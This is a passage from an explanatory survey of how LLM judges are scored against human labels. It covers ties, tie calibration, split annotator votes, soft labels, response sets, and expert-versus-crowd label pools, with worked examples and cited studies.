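- **Drop gold ties.** Only the 70 pairs with a winner count, and a judge that calls a tie on one of them is wrong. Judge 1 gets 60 of 70 and Judge 2 gets 48 of 70.
- **Drop all ties.** A pair counts only if the label and the judge both name a winner. Judge 1 still gets 60 of 70, but Judge 2 now gets 48 of 54.
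- **Match three ways.** All 100 pairs count, and the judge has to give exactly the same verdict as the label: A, B or tie. Judge 1 gets 60 and Judge 2 gets 48 + 18 = 66.
- **Give half credit.** This works like three-way matching, but a judge earns half a point when only one side calls a tie. Judge 1 gets 60 + 15 = 75. Judge 2 gets 66 + 14 = 80, because there are 28 such pairs.

| Rule | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
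|---|---|---|
| Drop gold ties | **85.7%** | 68.6% |
| Drop all ties | 85.7% | **88.9%** |
| Match three ways | 60% | **66%** |
| Give half credit | 75% | **80%** |

Judge 1 wins by 17 points if the developer drops only the gold ties, and loses under every other rule. No rule is right for all purposes. Dropping gold ties makes sense if the judge will always have to name a winner, but it doesn't test how the judge behaves when two answers are equally good. Dropping all ties means that a judge isn't scored on difficult pairs if it calls them ties. A judge that picked a winner in only the ten easiest pairs could score 100%, so a developer who uses this rule should also report how many pairs were left.

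A less obvious weakness of half credit is that it favours a judge that always calls a tie over one that picks winners at random, though neither takes the answers into account. In this example, a judge that called every pair a tie would score 65%, with full credit for the 30 gold ties and half credit for the other 70 pairs. A judge that picked a winner by tossing a coin would score about 50%.

Three-way matching requires meaningful gold ties, and its results depend on how many there are. With each judge's success rate on each type of pair held fixed, Judge 2 would be ahead only if ties made up more than 22% of the gold labels. Telling annotators to call ties sparingly could push the share below that level and put Judge 1 ahead, even though neither judge had changed.

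The simplest remedy is to publish the five counts, from which readers can calculate any of these rates. Deutsch and colleagues also propose separate figures for ties and for winners. Judge 2 calls 34 ties and is correct on 18, which is 53% of its tie calls and 60% of the 30 gold ties. When Judge 2 picks a winner, its choice matches the label 73% of the time, compared with 60% for Judge 1. Judge 2 is therefore the better choice if a wrong winner would be a serious problem and a person can look at the ties, while Judge 1 is better if every pair needs an answer.

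### Turning scores into ties

Some judges score each answer separately, and the developer works out the winner from the scores. How often the scores tie depends largely on the scale. Two answers often get the same mark out of three but almost never the same score to four decimal places.

Deutsch and colleagues found that machine translation metrics differ widely in how often they produce ties. In the English–German data from 2022, human experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, usually because neither contained an error. GEMBA, using GPT-4, tied 70% of pairs, while Metric-X, which produces decimal scores, tied 0.7%. Under three-way matching, Metric-X would miss nearly every human tie, even where its two scores differed only in the third decimal place.

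Tie calibration treats two metric scores as tied if the gap between them is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it tries every gap that occurs in the data and calculates the pairwise accuracy for each. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric and the human scores rank the same way, including pairs that both score as ties. The procedure then uses the threshold with the highest accuracy.

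Suppose a judge scores six pairs, and its higher score goes to the human favourite whenever there is one:

| Gap between the judge's scores | Human verdict | No threshold | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | tie | wrong | right | right |
| 0.2 | tie | wrong | right | right |
| 0.4 | winner | right | right | wrong |
| 0.5 | winner | right | right | wrong |
| 0.6 | tie | wrong | wrong | right |
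| 2.0 | winner | right | right | right |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

A threshold of 0.3 works best. A lower one misses ties, and a higher one erases real differences.

How ties were handled strongly affected the ranking of translation metrics. Earlier workshops had used versions of Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked 15th out of 18 under a version that counted every tie in a metric's scores as an error, first under another version, and sixth under pairwise accuracy with tie calibration.

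The version of the correlation that put GEMBA first gave no value for a sentence if a metric scored all its translations the same, and the organisers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by giving tied scores to all the translations of the hardest sentences. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding Metric-X's scores into a few coarse steps, which raised its correlation considerably. Pairwise accuracy prevents this because it counts every pair.

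Pairwise accuracy is easy to overrate when ties are common. Metric-X had the highest accuracy on the English–German data, at 60.5%, but a dummy metric that called every pair a tie scored 53.4%. An accuracy of 60% would be poor on data where people rarely call ties. Statistics that correct for chance address part of this problem.

Tie calibration sets the threshold on the same data that the developer then uses to score the judge, and that threshold may not suit other data. For BLEURT, a metric with decimal scores, the best threshold for Chinese–English translation in 2021 worked badly in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this happened because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. They consider the method fair for comparing metrics on one test set, since every metric gets its best threshold. But a developer who wants to know how a judge will do on new material should set the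 threshold on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another.

A threshold can also produce inconsistent results. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3 and a gap of 1 counts as a tie, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, yet the third beats the first. This doesn't matter when a developer counts matches on separate pairs, but it means the ties can't be used to rank the answers.

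*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) applied the method to an LLM judge. Three people and GPT-4 rated the correctness of model outputs on 20 kinds of task, using a scale from 1 to 3. Because the scale was so coarse, the human ratings tied in 55.7% of English pairs. GPT-4's ratings tied in 52.4% when it had a reference answer, and its best threshold was zero, so it needed no extra ties. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference, tied in only 10.4%.

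Doostmohammadi and colleagues set one threshold for each metric rather than one for each task. On some tasks, all the models did equally badly and people gave every output the same score. A threshold fitted to such a task could cover the whole scale, which would make any metric look perfect.

GPT-4 reached a pairwise accuracy of 81% on the English tasks with a reference answer and 62% without one. Since 55.7% of the human verdicts were ties, a grader that ignored the outputs and called every pair a tie would have scored about 56%, only slightly below GPT-4 without a reference.

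### Prompts with several correct answers

RewardBench 2 instead uses a ties subset of 102 prompts that each have several equally good answers. For example, "red" and "violet" are both correct answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow, but "pink" is not. The judge scores each answer separately, so it never has to declare a tie.

The result combines two conditions set by Malik and colleagues. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. For example, if a judge gives the correct answers "red" and "violet" 8.0 and 7.5, and the incorrect answer "pink" 4.0, it meets both conditions, because the correct answers differ by 0.5 and "violet" is 3.5 ahead of "pink". If it gave "red" 9, "violet" 5 and "pink" 4, it would meet only the first condition,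 because the scores would differ more between the two correct colours than between "violet" and the incorrect "pink".

This method doesn't need a threshold, because it compares one gap in the judge's scores with another. It also detects a strong preference for one answer, such as "red", which in training would teach a model to give that answer every time. But it works only when everyone can agree which answers are correct. There is no incorrect answer to compare with the two charity slogans in Land and Bikel's audit.

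### Where ties occur

People call ties most often when two models are closely matched. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) looked at pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 non-tie votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, and 21.1% among pairs in which the more popular model won no more than 60% of the non-tie votes.

Dropping ties removes more votes from the closest contests and makes the winner's lead look larger. If one model beats another by 60 votes to 40 and there are 25 ties, its win rate is 60% without the ties and 58% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model. Lee found that counting ties as half votes reduced the typical lead in the closer Arena contests from 13.3 to 10.5 percentage points above an even split. The number of votes needed to confirm a lead varies with the inverse square of its size, so the smaller lead requires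 about 60% more votes.

Dropping ties also makes judges look better than they are, as does filtering out disputed pairs. Both remove many of the close comparisons, where GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench was lowest.

### Judges that rarely call ties

LLM judges don't necessarily call ties where people do. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the Search Arena comparisons, it called a tie in only 4.25% of them, whereas people had called a tie or marked both answers as bad in almost 32%. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 called a tie in only about 9% of the comparisons that people had labelled in either of these ways.

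The prompt probably contributed to this. It defined a tie narrowly, as two answers that cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two good answers with different content would not qualify, and the prompt had no separate verdict for two bad ones. The 4.25% therefore applies to GPT-4.1 with this prompt, and other instructions might well produce more ties.

The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with a second automatic method, which splits the answers into individual facts and counts how many of the important ones each answer contains. It calls a tie when the two scores are within 0.07 of each other. On the 3,475 comparisons where people had picked a winner, the two methods did as follows:

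| | GPT-4.1 as judge | Counting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the person | 2,298 | 1,862 |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 | 817 |
| Tie | 75 | 796 |
| Agreement, dropping only human ties | **66.1%** | 53.6% |
| Agreement, dropping all ties | 67.6% | **69.5%** |

These results are a real case of the two-judge example. GPT-4.1 picks the right winner more often than the fact-counting method, but it also picks the wrong one more often because it almost never declares a tie. The fact-counting method looks far worse than GPT-4.1 if the developer drops only the human ties, but slightly better if the developer also drops the method's own ties.

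### Judges that call too many

The opposite problem can arise when developers try to correct a judge's biases. Judges tend to favour answers with citations, even when the citations add nothing, so developers often tell the judge to ignore them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else such instructions do. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a very strict one.

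In one set of pairs, the two answers had the same content, and one also had source labels. The correct verdict was a tie, but with the plain prompt GPT-5.5 chose the answer with labels 85.8% of the time. The stricter prompts turned such preferences into ties, as the researchers intended.

Another set had 100 pairs with a real difference in quality. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but only one had citations, and that one omitted or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the complete answer essentially every time. With the second-strictest prompt, Claude chose it in 71.5% of verdicts and DeepSeek in 79%, and both called a tie in the rest. With the strictest prompt, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in 11–15% of verdicts, and GPT-5.5 in 2%.

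Zhao and colleagues treat the strictest prompt, which nearly required ties, as a stress test. The results for the second-strictest are more worrying because it resembles instructions that developers use. Most of the extra ties also disagreed with the human labels. People had tied only 12% of the pairs that Claude tied with this prompt, and 15% of those that DeepSeek tied.

In a third set of pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific than the other, so a tie was a sensible verdict. People and LLM judges both called ties on nearly all of those pairs. A high tie rate is therefore not a fault in itself. To interpret it, a developer needs to know how people judged the same pairs.

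Several common checks would not detect the lost distinctions. When one answer was correct and the other wrong, the judges still picked the correct one at least 93% of the time. Dropping all ties would hide the problem completely. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 never chose the worse answer, so it would score 100% on the remaining 2% of verdicts.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two steps. A model first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion and reasoning, without the citations, and the judge then compares the two records. With this procedure, all three judges picked the better answer in at least 97% of verdicts. However, the procedure costs more than five times as much as a single call, and the model may already be doing part of the judging in the first step, because it explicitly notes any missing reasoning.

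## What is the right label when more than one answer is reasonable?

Three raters may clearly prefer response A while two clearly prefer B, or a rater may pick A but would also accept B as reasonable. A tie describes neither case. Many gold sets record a single winner for such pairs, so a judge that picks the other response loses a point even if many people would have picked it.

### Three causes of a split vote

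Suppose four annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. The fifth annotator may have made a careless error, such as misreading the question, and would change the verdict after a second look. Or they may want something different from the others, such as a shorter answer, and would vote for B again. Or they may find both verdicts reasonable, because the instructions don't say whether brevity or detail matters more, and have picked B only because the form required a choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this last case rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

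Developers want to remove careless errors from their labels but keep real differences of opinion, which are part of what the labels should measure. Collecting more votes on each pair helps separate the two. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of carelessly mislabeling a pair with a clear answer, two or more will do so on only about 2% of such pairs. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, requiring at least two dissenters on each item in a set of strongly disputed items. The reasoning fails if the same thing misleads several people, such as a confident but false claim.

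A developer can also study each annotator's record across many pairs. *BayesJudge*, a method by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, estimates how often each annotator reports one verdict when the underlying verdict is another, and adjusts for these habits when it combines the votes. It assumes that an annotator's habits are the same on every item. Neither approach shows whether a person who picked B would also have accepted A.

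### What people disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind two preference sets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

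To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each set and drew up ten causes. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs from each set to test whether they could apply the categories consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
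| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

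In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and either could suit some readers. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other imitates the server's command prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their figures make this plausible but don't measure carelessness directly. The last row of the table counts mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the split would still count as a disagreement about length. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed only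 moderately with each other about what the causes were.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) gives a clearer example of a disagreement that isn't an error. Seven people compared two responses, one of them a short rhyme that began "Off with your shoes". All seven said that response A was more qualified and response B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. They noticed the same differences but valued them differently. This is a single pair, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Preferences can also differ between groups of annotators, which *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures by testing judges against each group separately.

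### What a majority vote hides

When several people label a pair, developers usually take the majority verdict as the gold label. A 3–2 vote for A then produces the same label as a 5–0 vote, and a judge that picks B loses one point either way.

Consider 100 pairs with five annotators each. The annotators are unanimous on 60 pairs and split 3–2 on the other 40. Two judges each miss ten majority labels, but on different kinds of pair:

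| | Judge 1 misses ten unanimous pairs | Judge 2 misses ten split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 90% | 90% |
| Average agreement with individual annotators | 74% | 82% |

Judge 2 scores close to 84% on the second measure, which is the highest possible score and the one a judge would get by always siding with the majority. Judge 1 contradicted every annotator on ten pairs, but the usual agreement rate doesn't distinguish it from Judge 2.

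The majority label on a divided pair also depends partly on which annotators happen to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators prefer A, a random panel of five will produce a majority for B about 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 will do so about 15% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected votes from 25 annotators on each of 500 response pairs and found that the annotators often disagreed. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over the options.

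A simple remedy, recommended by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond correlation*, is to report the judge's results separately for unanimous and divided pairs. They did this for three match-ups between models on MT-Bench, using only comparisons with at least three human verdicts. Their percentages imply that people were unanimous on 51 of 126 comparisons. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 40 of those 51 (78%), and on 39 of the 59 (66%) where the majority had between 60% and 80% of the votes. The samples are small, but GPT-4's 11 misses on unanimous pairs are better evidence of a fault in the judge than its 20 misses on those divided ones.

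Reporting results separately also prevents a misleading comparison with people. When two annotators choose differently between A and B, their agreement is zero, while a coin toss always matches one of them. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that a random labeller can therefore appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other if enough items are disputed.

### How judges treat divided pairs

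Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge was less likely to name a winner when people disagreed. They used a standard judging prompt that also allows ties, and counted how often the judge picked one of the two responses:

| Annotators' verdicts | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
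| Strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner less often when people called a tie, but it picked one as often when people were strongly divided as when they all agreed.

This decisiveness can distort model comparisons, because the judge consistently favours one side of the disagreement. On divided pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. When a prompt had several possible meanings, a judge scoring responses one at a time gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several meanings and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. A model trained to ask for clarification will therefore lose points, even though its developer may have good reasons for training it that way.

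Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call pairs with more than one reasonable answer ties. That would protect models from losing points for a defensible choice. But a tie can also mean that people don't care which response they get, whereas on a strongly divided pair they care a good deal and want different things. A judge that can only choose A, B or a tie can't report whether people are indifferent or divided.

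They propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They trained a model to predict disagreement, ran it on the benchmark WildBench and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the compliant response every time. In eight more, the request was unclear. Filtering makes the benchmark fairer to cautious models, but it also removes the prompts that would show a developer which kind of response the judge favors.

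Judges may respond differently if they have an option for expressing uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". They were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. For most models, though, the most common mismatch was the model choosing this option when an individual annotator gave a definite answer.

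Disagreement between models may also be a sign that people would disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. A developer could run several judges and send the pairs they disagree on to human raters, even if each judge is decisive on its own.

### Soft labels and the distance between them

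A soft label records the proportion of votes for each answer instead of a winner, so a 3–2 vote becomes 60% A and 40% B. To compare a judge with a soft label, the developer needs proportions from the judge too, which can be found by, for example, running the judge many times. The developer then calculates how far apart the two distributions are.

Elangovan and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution, Q is the judge's and M is the average of the two, then:

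JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all possible verdicts, of P × log₂(P/M), and KL(Q‖M) works the same way. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a choice between two responses, it gives these distances:

| Judge's verdicts over many runs | Distance from a 3–2 vote | Distance from a 5–0 vote |
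|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's choice | 0.24 | 0 |
| Each response half the time | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Always the other response | 0.40 | 1 |

A judge that always picks the less popular response now loses much more on the unanimous pair than on the split one. However, on the split pair, a judge that picks at random scores higher than one that always picks the majority's favourite. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce how people vote, but not if it is to choose the better-liked response.

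Soft labels need many votes, because three annotators choosing between A and B can only produce shares of 0, one third, two thirds or 1, a very rough estimate of what a larger group would say. Elangovan and colleagues therefore group pairs by their most common human verdict. Within each group, they pool the human verdicts and the judge's verdicts separately, then calculate the distance between the two distributions. The score is the average distance across groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

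Pooling can hide errors on individual pairs. Suppose A wins ten pairs, eight by 5–0 and two by 3–2, so A gets 92% of the human votes. A judge that picks A on nine of the ten pairs has a rate of 90%, so the distance is almost zero. The distance is the same whether the judge picked B on a split pair or on a unanimous one. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend also reporting results for the items on which people agree.

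### Forced choices and response sets

Soft labels still start from votes in which each person had to choose one verdict. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this loses information before anyone combines the votes. They propose asking each rater to mark every verdict that could reasonably apply. The marked verdicts are that rater's response set.

A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty find only "yes" reasonable, 50 find only "no" reasonable and ten accept both. If they have to choose, all ten in the last group say "no". Guerdan and colleagues describe this step with a matrix, F, which gives the probability of each forced choice for each response set:

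| Forced choice | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the shares of the response sets gives the forced choices:

yes = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.4

no = 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6

Now compare two judges with these people, using an example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues. The judges' figures are shares of their answers over many runs:

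| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only "yes" | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Accepts only "no" | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Accepts both | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Forced choice when both are acceptable | no | yes | yes |
| **Forced choices, yes/no** | **40/60** | **40/60** | **50/50** |
| Finds "yes" reasonable | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Finds "no" reasonable | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge 1 reproduces the human raters' forced choices exactly, although its response sets are very different from theirs. Judge 2 has the same response sets as the raters and differs only in how it chooses in doubtful cases. A developer who compares forced choices, even as soft labels, will select Judge 1.

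This can lead to wrong decisions later. Suppose a website removes a comment if at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable description. The human response sets meet this threshold, so the site should remove the comment. Using Judge 2 would lead to the same decision, but Judge 1's figure of 40% would lead the site to leave the comment up.

Guerdan and colleagues detect the difference by adding up the squared gaps between the shares in the last two rows. The sum is (0.5 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 1.0)² = 0.17 for Judge 1 and 0 for Judge 2.

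Their main theorem is that a developer can work out the response sets from forced choices alone if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do whenever they find more than one verdict reasonable. In a plain yes/no task, the forced choices supply one independent number, the share of "yes", but the shares of the three response sets require two, since the third follows from the others.

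Knowing how people choose when they accept both verdicts would not be enough to work out how many people accept both. If they all toss a coin, a result of 40% "yes" and 60% "no" could come from a group in which nobody accepts both, one in which 30% accept only "yes", 50% only "no" and 20% both, or one in which 20% accept only "no" and 80% accept both. *BayesJudge* describes the same problem for preference pairs in its proof about forced choices and ties.

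A developer can make the yes/no task fully specified by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set (the answers a rater finds reasonable) then corresponds to exactly one option, so the developer can read the share of raters with each set directly from the votes. A tie option can do the same for preference pairs, but only if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever either response could reasonably be preferred. If some raters use it for equally good responses and others for pairs they can't decide on, the ambiguity remains.

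### How much a forced choice can cost

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models as judges, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small. The tasks included rating the toxicity of comments, the quality of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. Each model rated every item ten times as a forced choice and ten times as a response set.

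The existing human labels were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For example, if 40 people out of 100 choose "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 18 of the other 60 would also accept "toxic", so 58% in total would find it reasonable. The researchers varied β over the range they had measured in the models, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries.

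The researchers then selected the best judge by each measure of agreement and tested how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Selection by response sets gave the best results for every value of β. Measures based on a single gold label did worse even when β was small. The best soft-label measures did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by forced-choice agreement, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. This was the largest loss the researchers reported. It would probably be smaller on a random sample of comments, because the researchers had selected comments with low human agreement for this task.

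Developers who already have forced-choice labels may not need to relabel every item. Guerdan and colleagues used a small set of items rated in both formats to estimate how forced choices translate into response sets, then applied that estimate to the remaining items. This recovered most of the loss from using forced choices, with about 100 items rated in both formats according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix. In a separate simulation, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on a vaguer task.

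The experiment is good evidence that forced choices can mislead, because the differences between the models' response sets are real. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, since nobody asked the human raters which verdicts they found reasonable. The simulation used one value of β for all items in a task and assumed that a person who chose "toxic" would never also accept "not toxic". The method for reusing old labels also assumed a constant β, which probably made it look more accurate than it would be with real raters. The theory covers preference pairs from chatbots, but none of the 11 tasks used them, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

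Response sets also have practical drawbacks. A preference pair with a tie option has seven possible response sets, and a five-point scale has 31, so developers need more votes to estimate each set's share. Some raters may find it easier to mark two verdicts than to choose between them, while others may accept almost anything. "Reasonable" is also vague, so two people with the same opinion of a pair could mark different sets.

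### Can models predict how people will divide?

If a model could predict how people's votes split, a developer could get soft labels without paying for repeated votes. Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. On one of the datasets, HelpSteer2, the correlation across items between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23.

The models also did badly on a set of strongly divided HelpSteer2 pairs, where the minority had between a third and half of the votes. The best model's predictions of the vote share were off by 18 percentage points on average, while guessing 50% every time would have been off by at most 17. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they had no information that the researchers had picked only divided pairs.

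The way researchers asked for the model's prediction made a large difference. Asking it what share of annotators would choose each label nearly always predicted the split better than running it ten times and counting its answers, but counting was usually better for predicting the majority label. A judge that is good at predicting the majority label may therefore be poor at predicting the split. This is also a reason to be cautious about soft labels from repeated runs, which partly measure how consistent the judge is with itself.

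Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than comparable chat models on items that strongly divided annotators. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion datasets and found that the reasoning models' outputs were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models' outputs took account of people with different backgrounds. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause.

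These models are old, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar gap for emotions and proposes ways to calibrate the models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tests whether a panel of judges can reproduce the human distribution. It finds that variety among the judges is distinct from accuracy in matching people, and that the gap between the two depends on the task.

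In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared arguments, and an LLM judge matched their majority verdict 72% of the time. The judge's choices also correlated with the share of people who preferred each argument.

Training on individual votes helps too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response rather than just one. Of two HelpSteer2 pairs, one strongly divided and one not, their best model for this purpose would give the divided pair the higher disagreement score about 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. A 65% success rate is enough to help choose which pairs need more human votes, but too low to replace those votes.

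### When a single label is the right one

Many decisions need one answer. If a developer must send the same response to everyone, and 60% of people prefer A, sending A satisfies 60%. A judge that copied the human distribution would pick A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which would satisfy only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The majority label is the right target here, even though the copying judge would have a perfect soft-label score.

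A single label is also enough where the question has one correct answer and annotators differ only because some made mistakes. For an arithmetic problem, collecting response sets would only show who got it wrong. Elangovan and colleagues accept that one vote per pair may be enough if the aim is only to find out which of two models people prefer and one model wins overwhelmingly. With a fixed budget, votes on many different pairs usually give a more precise win rate than repeated votes on a few.

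The majority verdict isn't always the right label. A forum for children might remove any comment that at least a fifth of raters say could reasonably be called toxic, while a forum for political debate might require four fifths. If 40% of raters say this about a comment, its gold label would be "remove" on the first forum and "keep" on the second. Guerdan and colleagues therefore want the people who use a judge to decide how to resolve doubtful cases. Both forums can derive their labels from the same response sets, but not from a stored majority vote.

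## Does it matter who did the labelling?

Most gold sets have labels from a single annotator pool, such as crowdworkers, students or doctors. If another pool would have chosen different labels, the same judge would have a different agreement rate.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

Anik Jha measured this difference in *Whose Gold?*, using MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs. A pool of two has a majority only when both people agree, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher resolves splits. If every split counts as a tie, the two pools choose opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. That figure rises to 29.8% if the researcher resolves each split by choosing A over B, and either over a tie.

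Jha avoided the problem by basing the main result on the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) where both pools were unanimous, which needed no rule. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs), and on 14.4% one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner. Results were similar on the 246 MT-Bench comparisons where the benchmark's authors and the recruited experts were each unanimous. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

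Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, because pairs on which people agree are probably easier than the rest. That is plausible, but some of the 9.2% may be due to chance. Suppose 70% of experts and 70% of crowdworkers prefer A to B. Two random people will both pick A 49% of the time and both pick B 9% of the time. When two teams of two are each unanimous, they will therefore pick opposite winners about 26% of the time. Regrouping the four annotators into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker, would show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

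### Which pool do judges agree with?

Jha then had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) | Verdicts reversed by a position swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) | 44.6% |
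| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, between 1,383 and 1,904 for each judge. In Jha's planned main analysis, which used all the pairs, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals touched zero. The direction of the gap is the same throughout, but its size is uncertain.

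Jha's first attempt to replicate the result failed. With half as many pairs, Qwen3.6-27B leaned towards the crowd by 3.2 points (interval −1.2 to 7.3). The gap became clear only after Jha increased the sample to the size used for the first judge. Adding data after a failed test makes a false positive more likely, but Jha reported the failure, and a third judge from a different developer later leaned the same way.

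Jha also withdrew the explanation that random errors in the labels produced the gap. If expert labels contained more random errors, every judge would agree with them less, and the most accurate judge would have the largest gap. Instead, the judge that changed its verdict most often after a position swap had the largest gap. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the three intervals overlap and the gaps across all pairs don't follow the same order. The cause is still unknown. Jha suggests that these models may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but could not test this without knowing what the data contained.

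### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

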